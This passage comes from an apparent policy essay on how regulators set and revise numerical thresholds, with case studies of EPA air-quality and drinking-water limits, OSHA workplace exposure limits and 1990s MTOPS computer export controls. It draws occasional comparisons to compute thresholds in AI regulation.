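| Previous limit | 15 | 80 (84 in practice, because of rounding) |
| Committee's advice | 13 to 14 | 60 to 70 |
| EPA's choice | 15 | 75 |
| Court ruling | Sent back in 2009 for a better explanation | Upheld in 2013 |
| Next change | 12, in 2012 | 70, in 2015 |

The EPA cut the daily fine-particle limit from 65 to 35 but kept the annual limit at 15, which the committee had wanted to lower too. Studies in Phoenix, Santa Clara County, California, and eight Canadian cities had linked short periods of pollution to ill health in places where the annual average was already below 15. The EPA did not dispute those findings, but replied that studies of short-term exposure were a better basis for the daily limit and that it would set the annual limit from studies of long-term exposure.

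The committee wrote to the Administrator after the proposal, which it had never done before, and wrote again after the final decision. In the second letter, dated 29 September 2006, the members unanimously said that the annual limit lacked the margin of safety the law requires.

States and health groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's explanation in detail in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). The committee had warned that some cities have high average pollution but rarely exceed the new daily limit of 35, so the limit would not make them clean up. The EPA argued that measures to cut pollution on the worst days would also cut it on ordinary days, as they had in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But according to the study it relied on, controls on other pollutants had probably caused the improvement in those cities, and the judges found that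 the EPA had not explained why controls on fine particles would have the same effect. They also found that the agency had been too quick to dismiss two studies linking fine particles to weaker lungs in children.

The EPA won on other points. The committee thought the agency's risk assessment was reliable. On one set of assumptions, it predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's limits, and the states argued that an annual limit of 12 might prevent up to 80% of them. The EPA distrusted these figures because the underlying studies could not show whether particles were harmless below some level. The judges accepted this reasoning because the agency had considered the evidence and explained its doubts.

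Although the plaintiffs won, the court left the limit of 15 in force while the EPA reconsidered it, because striking it down would have removed what protection it gave. The limit stayed at 15 until December 2012, almost four years after the ruling. The committee's objections before the decision had helped the plaintiffs' case. The judges refused to consider its strongest statement, the September letter, because it arrived after the Administrator had signed the rule.

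Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) concluded from the ruling that independent advisers' views matter in court even when an agency overrides them. A lawyer at Foley Hoag went further and called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a limit to survive, but the ozone case shows that a limit can survive without that agreement.

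All 23 members of the ozone panel agreed in October 2006 that there was "no scientific justification" for keeping the limit at 80 parts per billion. They recommended 60 to 70, and in March 2008 the EPA chose 75. Mississippi and several industry groups thought 75 was too strict, other states and health groups thought it was too weak, and both sides sued. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to the health limit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013).

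The dispute was about how ozone affects people at levels below 80 parts per billion. Some of the most direct evidence came from experiments by a researcher named Adams, in which 30 volunteers breathed ozone at several concentrations, including 60 and 80 but nothing in between. At 60, no more than six lost a tenth or more of their lung function. The committee pointed out that the volunteers were healthy and that asthmatics and children react more strongly. But one of its own scientific advisers called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought the changes at 60 might be normal variation.

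Population studies had also linked ozone to illness at levels well below 75. The EPA doubted that ozone alone was responsible at such low levels, because people were also breathing other pollutants. It said a limit below 75 would bring significant extra protection only if the risks continued well below the levels tested in the key experiments and ozone caused the illnesses in the population studies, and it was "not prepared to make these assumptions".

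### Scientific findings and acceptable risk

The result depended on what kind of advice the committee had given. If it had concluded that ozone was likely to harm people at 70, the EPA would have needed a scientific reason to disagree, and the D.C. Circuit said general remarks about uncertainty would have been unacceptable. If the committee meant only that 70 was a sensible precaution, it was judging how much risk to accept, a judgment Congress gave to the Administrator.

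The committee had cited "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 70 but had not said whether its recommendation was a scientific judgment or a policy one. It had also acknowledged uncertainty about what level would fully protect people. The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels* (2013) explains that the court assumed the recommendation was a policy judgment, so the EPA's own policy judgment prevailed.

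This seems right in principle, though it put the committee in a difficult position. Scientists have not found a level below which ozone is harmless, so any limit leaves some risk, and no experiment can show how much risk is acceptable. The committee could have made its advice harder to override by reporting separately the lowest level at which it expected harm, how confident it was, and how much extra safety margin it wanted. Advisers on an AI threshold, such as the EU's scientific panel, will have the same problem. They can estimate how much a model helps a novice build a weapon, but how much help to allow is a policy choice.

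The EPA lost part of both cases. The act requires a second set of limits to protect things other than health, such as crops and visibility. Both times, the committee recommended a separate limit measured in a different way, but the EPA reused the health limit. For ozone, the Congressional Research Service says the EPA rejected the advice after the White House intervened. The agency defended its choice by comparing it with a seasonal limit of 21 (in a unit that adds up exposure over a growing season), although the committee had recommended no more than 15. An Administrator has wide freedom to judge how much protection is enough but has to make that judgment, and the court sent both limits back because the EPA had never done so.

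The EPA eventually tightened both health limits at least as far as the committee had advised. Its 2012 fine-particle limit was stricter than the committee had asked for in 2006, and its 2015 ozone limit was at the top of the recommended range. Each departure from the advice therefore lasted for years, whether or not the court found fault with it. The later limits do not prove that the committee was right the first time, because new studies had appeared by then.

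### The fight over membership

In December 2006, about ten weeks after the committee's second letter, the EPA announced that the committee would no longer approve the staff's policy paper. Members would have to comment on it during the public comment period instead. The agency said it wanted to finish reviews on time. It has since resumed sending the committee drafts. From 2017, successive administrations went further and replaced the members.

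On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA Administrator, declared that an EPA research grant was a conflict of interest and barred anyone holding one from the committee. The ban disqualified many academics, including some serving members, but did not affect most scientists with industry ties, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Timeline of Changes to the Air Quality Standards Review Process*, which is openly critical of the changes.

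The EPA disbanded the particulate panel on 10 October 2018, and panel members reported getting the news by email. That left the particulate and ozone reviews to the committee alone. By then the administration had replaced all seven committee members, and none of the new ones was an epidemiologist. This was a serious gap, because much of the case for a tighter particle limit came from epidemiology.

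The new members noticed the problem too. In December 2018, three of them asked for the ozone panel to be reinstated, and in April 2019 the committee asked the EPA to reappoint the particulate panel. Instead, Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, appointed 12 consultants that September. Members had to send them questions through the committee's chair, so the consultants could not debate the evidence with each other as a panel would. Wheeler picked six of the ten nominees with industry ties but only six of the 43 from academia.

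Eighteen members of the disbanded panel met anyway for two days and recommended a tighter particle limit in October 2019. That December the official committee was divided but advised keeping the limit. EPA staff wrote in January 2020 that the evidence could reasonably call the limit into question. In 2006 the committee and the staff had both pressed a reluctant Administrator to do more, but this time the committee's advice supported an Administrator who wanted no change.

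The bar on grant holders ended on 10 February 2020, when a federal court in New York ruled that the EPA had broken the law in how it adopted the rule. The decision came too late to affect either review, because the committee had already finished its particulate advice and agreed on its ozone advice two days after the ruling.

In 2021 President Biden's EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the committee, according to the American Thoracic Society's *EPA Dismisses Trump Appointed Members From EPA Panels* (2021). He reappointed two of them when he named a new committee, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*.

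On 28 January 2025, the day before the Senate confirmed Lee Zeldin as Administrator, the EPA again dismissed the whole committee. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reports that some of the members dismissed from it and from the agency's general science board had two or three years left to serve. The committee had no members for more than 13 months, until Zeldin named replacements on 9 March 2026. In that time, the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 fine-particle limit.

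The new chair is Tony Cox, a consultant who also led the committee during the disputed 2019 review. The other six, listed in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026), include state regulators from Indiana and Texas and employees of Nucor, a steelmaker, and Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven is an academic researcher, although many academics were nominated. Reilly and Guillén expect the committee to advise on the current reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

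Two rounds of advice on ozone give some idea of how much the committee's membership matters. In February 2020 the committee advised keeping the limit at 70. Regan's committee later approved the same 2020 science assessment, but in June 2023 a majority of its members recommended 55 to 60, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*. EPA staff supported 70 both times.

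New science can explain little of this, because both committees worked from the same assessment. The 2023 majority wanted the EPA to make more use of population and animal studies, and its members may also have been less willing to accept risk, but these two reasons are hard to separate. The 2020 committee had no ozone panel to help it, so some of the difference may also reflect expertise.

### Whether the Administrator should choose the advisers

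Each side in the dispute over the committee's membership has accused the other of politicising science. Earthjustice called the 2025 dismissals a "purge", while the EPA said it was reversing "the politicization" of the committee under President Biden. Political appointment has a better defence than the EPA's, and much of it follows from the ozone ruling.

If a recommended limit always includes a judgment about acceptable risk, the advisers are helping to make policy and should answer, at least indirectly, to someone voters can remove. A committee that chose its own successors would give a small group of specialists lasting influence over rules that cost billions of dollars a year. An Administrator can also appoint people whom scientists might overlook, such as the state officials who have to write the clean-up plans. Zeldin gave this as the reason for appointing two of them. The public can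 see who the appointees are, and the EPA still has to defend its decision in court.

This is a good argument for letting the Administrator make the final decision, which the act already does, but a weaker one for letting the same person replace all the advisers at once. The duty to explain matters only when the committee disagrees with the Administrator, and an Administrator who appoints seven sympathetic members can avoid disagreement. In December 2020 the EPA kept both the particulate and ozone limits with the committee's support, so despite four years of public argument about the membership, it did not have to justify departing from the committee's main advice.

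Barring people with conflicts of interest would not solve the problem either. Pruitt's rule excluded scientists with EPA grants, who may have to assess their own research for an agency that could fund them again. That concern was real, but the rule did not exclude people who work for manufacturers, who also have a conflict because stricter limits can cost their employers money. Excluding both groups would be more even-handed, but it would rule out many of the people who know the subject best.

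Replacing the committee after every change of government may eventually make its advice less useful. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), the lawyer who once called the committee's support necessary and sufficient suggests that judges could start to question its objectivity and give its recommendations less weight. Courts would then be less likely to uphold an Administrator's decision because it followed careful scientific advice, or to overturn one because it ignored that advice.

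## Drinking-water limits with a review quota and workplace limits with no review duty

The air-quality reviews cover only six pollutants. Drinking water and workplace air can contain thousands of harmful substances, so regulators have to choose which ones to limit as well as how strictly. In 1986 Congress gave the EPA a quota of drinking-water contaminants to regulate. In contrast, it let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopt an existing list of limits for chemicals in workplace air in 1971 and set no date for reviewing them.

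### The 1986 quota

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 required the EPA to start from limits that the US Public Health Service had published in 1962. The agency could add more, but between 1976 and 1986 it added a limit for only one new group of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024). In 1986 Congress, frustrated by the slow pace, ordered the EPA to regulate 83 contaminants by June 1989, then another 25 every three years.

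The quota sped up regulation. The EPA regulated 23 contaminants in 1986 and added 60 more over the next ten years. But the agency missed many of its deadlines (Tiemann 1999, *Safe Drinking Water Act Amendments of 1996*). By 1996 it hadn't finished the rules for arsenic, sulphate and radioactive substances that Congress had wanted by 1989, and it had only proposed rules towards the first batch of 25.

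The quota also counted contaminants without regard to how dangerous they were, so a rare chemical counted as much as a common and deadly one. In 1993 the parasite Cryptosporidium spread through Milwaukee's water supply and caused an outbreak of illness, and members of Congress asked whether the quota had distracted the EPA from microbes that make people ill immediately. Small towns also had to pay for each new rule, and a House committee concluded that the schedule had raised costs for the country's roughly 52,000 small water systems without a matching gain in health.

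### The 1996 replacement

In 1996 Congress dropped the 25-contaminant quota and required a series of decisions instead.

| What the EPA must do | When |
|---|---|
| List unregulated contaminants that may need a limit | Every five years, from 1998 |
| Decide whether to regulate at least five of them | Every five years, from 2001 |
| Propose a limit for each one it decides to regulate | Within 24 months of the decision |
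| Issue the final limit | Within 18 months of the proposal, or 27 with an extension |
| Review every existing limit | At least every six years |

The EPA can decide to regulate a contaminant only if it may harm health, it occurs in water systems often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and regulating it offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce risk. The Administrator alone judges the last condition. The agency then sets a goal at a level where it expects no harm, with a margin of safety, and sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. Unlike with the air limits, it must consider cost.

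The EPA still has a quota, but it can now meet it by deciding not to regulate, which is what it has nearly always decided. In five rounds it has made final decisions on 41 contaminants and chosen to regulate two, PFOA and PFOS. Both are PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly. In the third round it made only four final decisions, one short of the minimum, because it postponed one on strontium.

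The latest round ended in March 2026 with nine decisions not to regulate. The EPA started with 81 contaminants and contaminant groups, according to its *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026). It dropped 46 because they clearly lacked enough data on health effects or on how often they turn up in tap water. After a closer look at the other 35, it assessed 14 against the legal criteria and reached decisions on nine. In testing, each of the nine exceeded the EPA's health reference level in no more than 0.2% of water systems, and four never exceeded it.

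PEER, a campaign group for public employees, argues that the EPA's process for regulating drinking-water contaminants achieves nothing. It counts 209 chemicals or groups that the EPA has listed since 1998 and says that only PFOA and PFOS have led to final limits (PEER's *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026)). Water systems don't have to meet those limits until 2029, and in May 2026 the EPA proposed a further two-year delay, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

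PEER's figures make the process look somewhat worse than it is, because the candidate list is deliberately broad and many of the chemicals on it probably don't need a national limit. But the EPA often can't tell which ones do, partly because Congress generally lets it order national testing for no more than 30 unregulated contaminants every five years. A duty to decide doesn't help much if the agency lacks the data to decide difficult cases.

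### What the six-year reviews changed

The EPA has finished four reviews of its existing drinking-water limits. The table combines the results of those reviews, from the EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024), with the Congressional Research Service's list of every limit the EPA had issued or revised by September 2024.

| Review | Finished | Limits found worth revising | Revised by September 2024 |
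|---|---|---|---|
| First | July 2003 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | March 2010 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | January 2017 | 8 | 0 |
| Fourth | July 2024 | 0 | n/a |

These reviews ran slightly late, with gaps ranging from six years and eight months to seven and a half years. The five-yearly air reviews overran by about three years on average. I suspect the water reviews ran closer to schedule because they have so little to decide.

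In a drinking-water review, the EPA only has to name candidates for revision, which starts a longer process that it can later abandon. An air review has to end in a formal decision on the limit itself.

Few of the 13 candidates got any further. The EPA revised its rule on coliform bacteria in 2013, ten years after the first review picked it out. Of the four chemicals from the second review, it dropped two in 2017 and had not revised the limits for the others, the solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene, when the fourth review classed them as a low priority or offering little benefit. The eight from the third review concern microbes and the by-products of disinfection. Environmental groups sued over them in 2019, and a settlement gave the EPA until July 2025 to propose changes, according to the article *Is Your Water System Ready for the Potential MDBP Rule Revisions?*

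In its fourth review, the EPA examined 73 of its 94 limits, leaving out six new ones for PFAS and 15 that it had recently revised or was already working on. It generally ignored evidence published after December 2021, so the review was two and a half years out of date when it appeared. EPA's *Six-Year Review 4 of Drinking Water Standards* shows that the agency had new information on nearly 50 of the limits but thought revising them was a low priority or would achieve little. For nine others, it was waiting for a health assessment.

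Nitrate, which gets into water from fertiliser and manure, was one of four contaminants for which the EPA cited emerging information or gaps in the data. The agency kept the nitrate limit at 10 milligrams per litre. In November 2026, 16 groups asked it to cut the limit to 1 milligram per litre, arguing that nitrate raises the risk of cancer at levels the law allows (Food & Water Watch's *Petition for Revised Nitrate/Nitrite Maximum Contaminant Level and Goal* (2026)).

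In 1996 Congress ordered the EPA to revise its arsenic limit by 1 January 2001. The EPA published the new limit three weeks late, cutting it from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. In this case, a deadline for one named substance worked much better than a general duty to review everything, although Congress can't set one for every chemical.

The 1996 law also requires any revision to maintain or increase the protection of health. That makes sense for limits on a poison, but it would be awkward for an AI compute threshold, which may need to go up as well as down.

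### Perchlorate

Perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel and fireworks, can disrupt the thyroid and so harm brain development in fetuses and infants. The EPA put it on the first candidate list in 1998 and had water systems test for it from 2001 to 2005. In 2008 the agency provisionally decided not to regulate perchlorate, but in February 2011, after more public comment, it reversed that decision. By law, the agency then had two years to propose a limit and another 18 months to finalize it.

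The EPA missed both dates. Its outside science advisers had urged it to build a better model of how perchlorate affects thyroid hormones, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over the delay in 2016. In 2019 the agency proposed a limit of 56 micrograms per litre, but also asked for comments on limits of 18 and 90 and on setting no limit. In July 2020 it chose no limit and withdrew its 2011 decision, because the new model suggested that perchlorate rarely reached harmful levels in tap water. The EPA reviewed that choice in 2022, under President Biden, and kept it.

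The D.C. Circuit overturned the withdrawal in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023). The act gives the EPA wide discretion over whether to regulate a contaminant, but once the agency decides to regulate one, it "shall" issue a limit. The EPA objected that this would tie it to outdated science. The court replied that the agency must use new science to choose the level, but may not use it to reopen the decision to regulate. According to NRDC, one of the three judges agreed with the result but not with this reading of the law, and found that the EPA's reasons for withdrawing were inadequate.

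In January 2026 the EPA proposed perchlorate limits of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre and asked for comments on all three. It must sign a final rule by 21 May 2027, according to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*. If it meets that deadline, it will have taken more than 16 years to set a limit after deciding to regulate, compared with the three and a half years Congress allowed.

The ruling stopped the EPA from cancelling an overdue duty. But it may also force the agency to write a limit that helps few people, and an agency that can't reverse a decision to regulate has a reason to avoid making one. That probably isn't the main reason such decisions are so rare, since they were rare long before 2023.

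### Workplace limits from a 1968 list

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates chemicals in workplace air. The 1970 law that created it gave it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual public procedure. In 1971 it adopted about 400 exposure limits this way. Most came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) that already applied to federal contractors. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private body of workplace-health specialists.

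ACGIH updates its list every year, but the law does not require OSHA to follow those updates or to review its own limits on any schedule. American states have similarly adopted the AI threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order that has since been revoked.

In January 1989 OSHA tried to catch up all at once by tightening 212 limits and adding 164 for substances that had none, relying heavily on ACGIH's newer values. It estimated that the changes would prevent about 700 deaths a year. Unions sued because they thought some limits were too weak, and industry groups sued because they thought others were too strict.

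A federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the entire update in July 1992, in AFL-CIO v. OSHA. The judges accepted that OSHA could cover hundreds of substances in one rule but held that it had to justify each limit separately. It had to show that workers faced a significant risk at existing exposure levels, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that the affected industries could meet it. OSHA had mostly summarised a few studies for each chemical and then set a limit without estimating the risk. It had also judged feasibility across broad sectors of industry. In 1993 the agency went back to enforcing the 1971 limits.

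The requirement to prove a significant risk came from a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978, OSHA had cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court threw out the new limit because the agency had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. OSHA did the analysis and issued the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, seven years after the ruling, on a much firmer basis.

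Since 1992 OSHA has had to work largely one substance at a time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA's safety and health standards had taken more than seven years each on average. OSHA said in 2014 that 95% of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971. The table shows how far four of these limits have fallen behind. Values are in parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

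| Chemical | Legal limit since 1971 | 1989 limit, struck down | ACGIH value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| n-Hexane (a solvent in glues) | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Toluene (a solvent in paints) | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Carbon disulphide (used to make rayon) | 20 | 4 | 1 |

An employer can therefore expose workers to ten times as much toluene as ACGIH recommends without breaking OSHA's limit. Some companies follow the newer values voluntarily, and California sets its own stricter limits, but for most American workers ACGIH's yearly revisions have no legal force.

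Congress could make OSHA's limits follow ACGIH's automatically, but that would give a private body the power to make law. ACGIH considers only health, so an industry might be unable to meet some of its values. The researchers Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem also raised doubts about its independence in 1988, when they found that unpublished information from companies had played an important part in its limits for 104 substances. OSHA would have good reason to check the evidence behind each value before adopting it, but under the 1992 ruling that check is the slow part of setting a limit.

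## Export controls on fast computers as an earlier threshold on computing power

Toluene is as poisonous now as it was in 1971, so OSHA's limit on it becomes outdated only as scientists learn more. A limit on computing power also becomes outdated as computers get faster. The closest precedent for the compute thresholds in today's AI laws is a set of US export controls from the 1990s, which required a licence to sell any computer above a set speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. The government restricted these sales because fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons and help intelligence agencies break codes. It had to keep raising the set speed as cheap, common machines caught up with it.

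### The unit and the levels

In 1991 the Commerce Department, which issues export licences, began rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the figure from a machine's design, so it measured raw speed rather than performance on a given task. MTOPS is a rate, unlike the training compute in AI laws, which is the total number of operations used to train a model.

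McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, date the level of 195 MTOPS to 1992. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, and the government essentially banned sales to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. The levels for tier 2 were fairly generous and reached 45,000 MTOPS in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the speed, in MTOPS, above which a sale to those countries needed a licence.

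| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (level for advance notice) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over ten years the level rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every year. AI training compute has been growing much faster, at about fivefold a year. The increases in the level were also uneven. The civilian level stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then two presidents raised it in five steps to 27 times that figure in two and a half years.

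The export-control threshold was raised far more quickly than the EPA completed its air-quality reviews, which took eight years on average. The President could change the threshold without a multi-year scientific assessment, and computer companies pressed hard for each increase. Without these increases, the rules would soon have covered office equipment. By 2004, a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

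### How officials chose a level

Congress offered the Commerce Department an automatic way to raise thresholds long before anyone used MTOPS. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the department's regulations "may, where appropriate, provide for annual increases in the performance levels" of goods that need a licence. Goods that fell below the new level would come off the control list, unless another department objected and the Secretary of Commerce upheld the objection. Congress wanted licence requirements to disappear as goods became obsolete. But the clause was optional and gave no formula for the increases. Judging by the irregular dates in the table, the department never used it for fast computers.

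The 1979 act also required the Secretary to appoint a technical advisory committee for goods that were hard to evaluate if a substantial part of the industry asked for one in writing. Each committee was made up of company and government representatives and normally met at least every three months. Company members could serve for no more than four years in a row.

In one respect these committees had more power than CASAC, the EPA's air-quality advisers. A committee could certify, with documents, that buyers in controlled countries could get comparable goods from abroad. The department then had to investigate and, if it agreed, drop the licence requirement unless the President objected on national security grounds. The obvious weakness was that many of the members worked for companies that wanted to sell the goods.

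For the 1996 levels, the Commerce and Defense Departments also commissioned a study from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. Their *Building on the Basics* (1995) in effect gave the government a lower and an upper bound. It made little sense to set the level below the speed of machines already too common to track, or above the speed at which important military programs ran.

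To decide which machines were too common to track, the researchers considered their power, size, entry price and ease of upgrading, the number sold, and whether manufacturers sold them through resellers. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled, and that the same would be true of those up to 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. The two bounds therefore met at about 7,000 MTOPS.

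This was a sensible way to frame the question, but the study had little evidence for its answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the study in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) and found no data to support the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The researchers had written, for example, that tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. They also had not assessed what countries such as China could do with faster machines, although their assignment included this. The principal author told GAO that the government didn't have the information.

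Officials then set the level for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the speeds the researchers considered uncontrollable. They could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, though GAO cautioned that the new levels might not account for the whole drop.

### The report to Congress and the six-month wait

The 1996 rules left exporters to work out whether a buyer was military, which was especially hard in China. Soon afterwards, 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules through the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If another department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

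The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover three things:

- how far buyers could get computers between the old and new levels from other countries
- all the significant military uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on national security

The Clean Air Act's deadline pushes an agency to review a number it might prefer to leave alone. The 1998 defence act instead slowed a government that was keen to change the level, and it set no deadline for reviewing it.

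The wait was long for such a fast-moving market. In July 1999 President Clinton told Congress that he would raise the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS. When the wait ended, around the start of February 2000, he was already announcing the next increase, to 12,500. In August 2000, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), Clinton could raise the licence level to 28,000 at once, but the matching notice level could not apply until late February 2001. By then he had announced a licence level of 85,000, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) added to the rules. Congress had cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

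### Whether the government justified the increases

GAO audited these decisions repeatedly and found fault each time. The White House report for the August 2000 increase relied on industry forecasts for the following six months. Companies expected an eight-processor, 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the level slightly higher, at 28,000. The report mentioned only 22 military uses of computers up to that speed. A 1998 government-sponsored study had listed 172, of which 47 ran at between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. Defense Department officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review. In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO found the next increase, to 85,000, "not adequately justified" either.

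The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the best documented. It began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies in August 2001. In a December report to Congress, the President predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would run at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report, and *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making such a server by May. The others planned to start later or not at all, because there was too little software and too few customers.

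The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast through a formal study of foreign supply. Officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies. Congress had guarded against relying on industry's unverified claims in 1979, at least for individual licence applications. Under that year's act, an applicant's uncorroborated claims do not count as proof that foreign companies sell the same goods.

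GAO also faulted the President's report on national security, because it did not discuss what China or Russia might do with computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS. Such computers met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Government nuclear scientists had concluded in 2001 that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. Defense officials acknowledged that the administration had chosen the level based on the market and on what it thought it could control.

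Commerce replied that it had consulted other departments, allies and its advisory committee, and that most allied governments wanted to end controls on computers. It also argued that the three questions in the 1998 act were out of date because they did not account for buyers' ability to link small computers. The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but said the conclusion was still right because fast computers could no longer be controlled. It believed weapons designers could do nearly all their work on uncontrolled machines, "although it may take slightly longer".

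GAO had the stronger argument about the evidence. A forecast that is wrong about nine out of ten companies is a poor basis for a security decision, and a few phone calls would have revealed the error. But GAO was asking whether foreign companies sold equally fast machines, while Commerce cared more about whether anyone could stop that much computing power from spreading. On that broader question, the departments were probably closer to the truth. GAO itself had called the controls ineffective in December 2000, and Commerce quoted that finding in its defense.

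The increase also made American controls looser than those of the country's partners. Since 1996 the United States had coordinated its controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries at the time. The other members still had a level of 28,000 MTOPS, and some complained that the United States had acted alone. Commerce said the official American level was also still 28,000 and that it had only created an exception up to 190,000. In practice, the exception let American companies sell much faster machines without a licence.

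### When a higher level stopped helping

By 2000 the export controls had problems with both the level of their threshold and the unit used to measure it. Officials can fix a level that is too low or too high by picking a better number. But when the unit no longer sorts machines by what matters, no number works well.

The main cause was clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. The department's advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The licence level for civilian buyers was then 7,000, and even after the August 2000 increase it was only 28,000. A buyer who was refused one large machine could link dozens of small ones, none of which needed a licence. Raising the level to 70,000 would have reflected what clusters could do, but buyers could still have exceeded it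 by adding more machines. One of the clusters pictured in GAO's 2000 report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

The unit had failed for many uses but not all, because a cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, but running them was laborious because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs by hand. Some problems also can't be split into parts for separate machines. Defense Department officials still disagreed in 2002 about whether clusters had made the controls useless.

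MTOPS was also becoming a poor guide to single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and company representatives found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They thought MTOPS was still good enough for a single processor but recommended re-evaluating any such measure every two years. By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

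MTOPS was difficult to replace because Congress had written it into the 1998 act. At a Wassenaar meeting in December 2001, the United States refused to support a European proposal to drop the unit for computers, partly because American law required its use. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions.

Nobody had an obvious substitute either. The advisory committee considered counting processors, but experts could not agree on what counts as a processor. It also considered Linpack, a standard speed test, but the results varied with the operating system. Company representatives warned that designers would find ways around any such test.

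Other experts suggested tying the level to the market. Under a plan from Sandia, another weapons laboratory, Commerce would identify every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the level at a multiple of one processor's speed. Others would have required licences only for machines fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Either method would have updated the level as computers got faster. But a government official told GAO that the sales-based index was flawed because it had no basis in national security. Most of the ideas also did not address clusters.

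### The new unit of 2006

The government finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau is the Commerce Department's export office under a newer name. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of operations per second, but only high-precision additions and multiplications, and it gives different weights to different machines:

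adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A vector processor applies one instruction to a series of numbers at once. Specialised supercomputers used vector processors, while most clusters used ordinary ones. The new licence level was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion.

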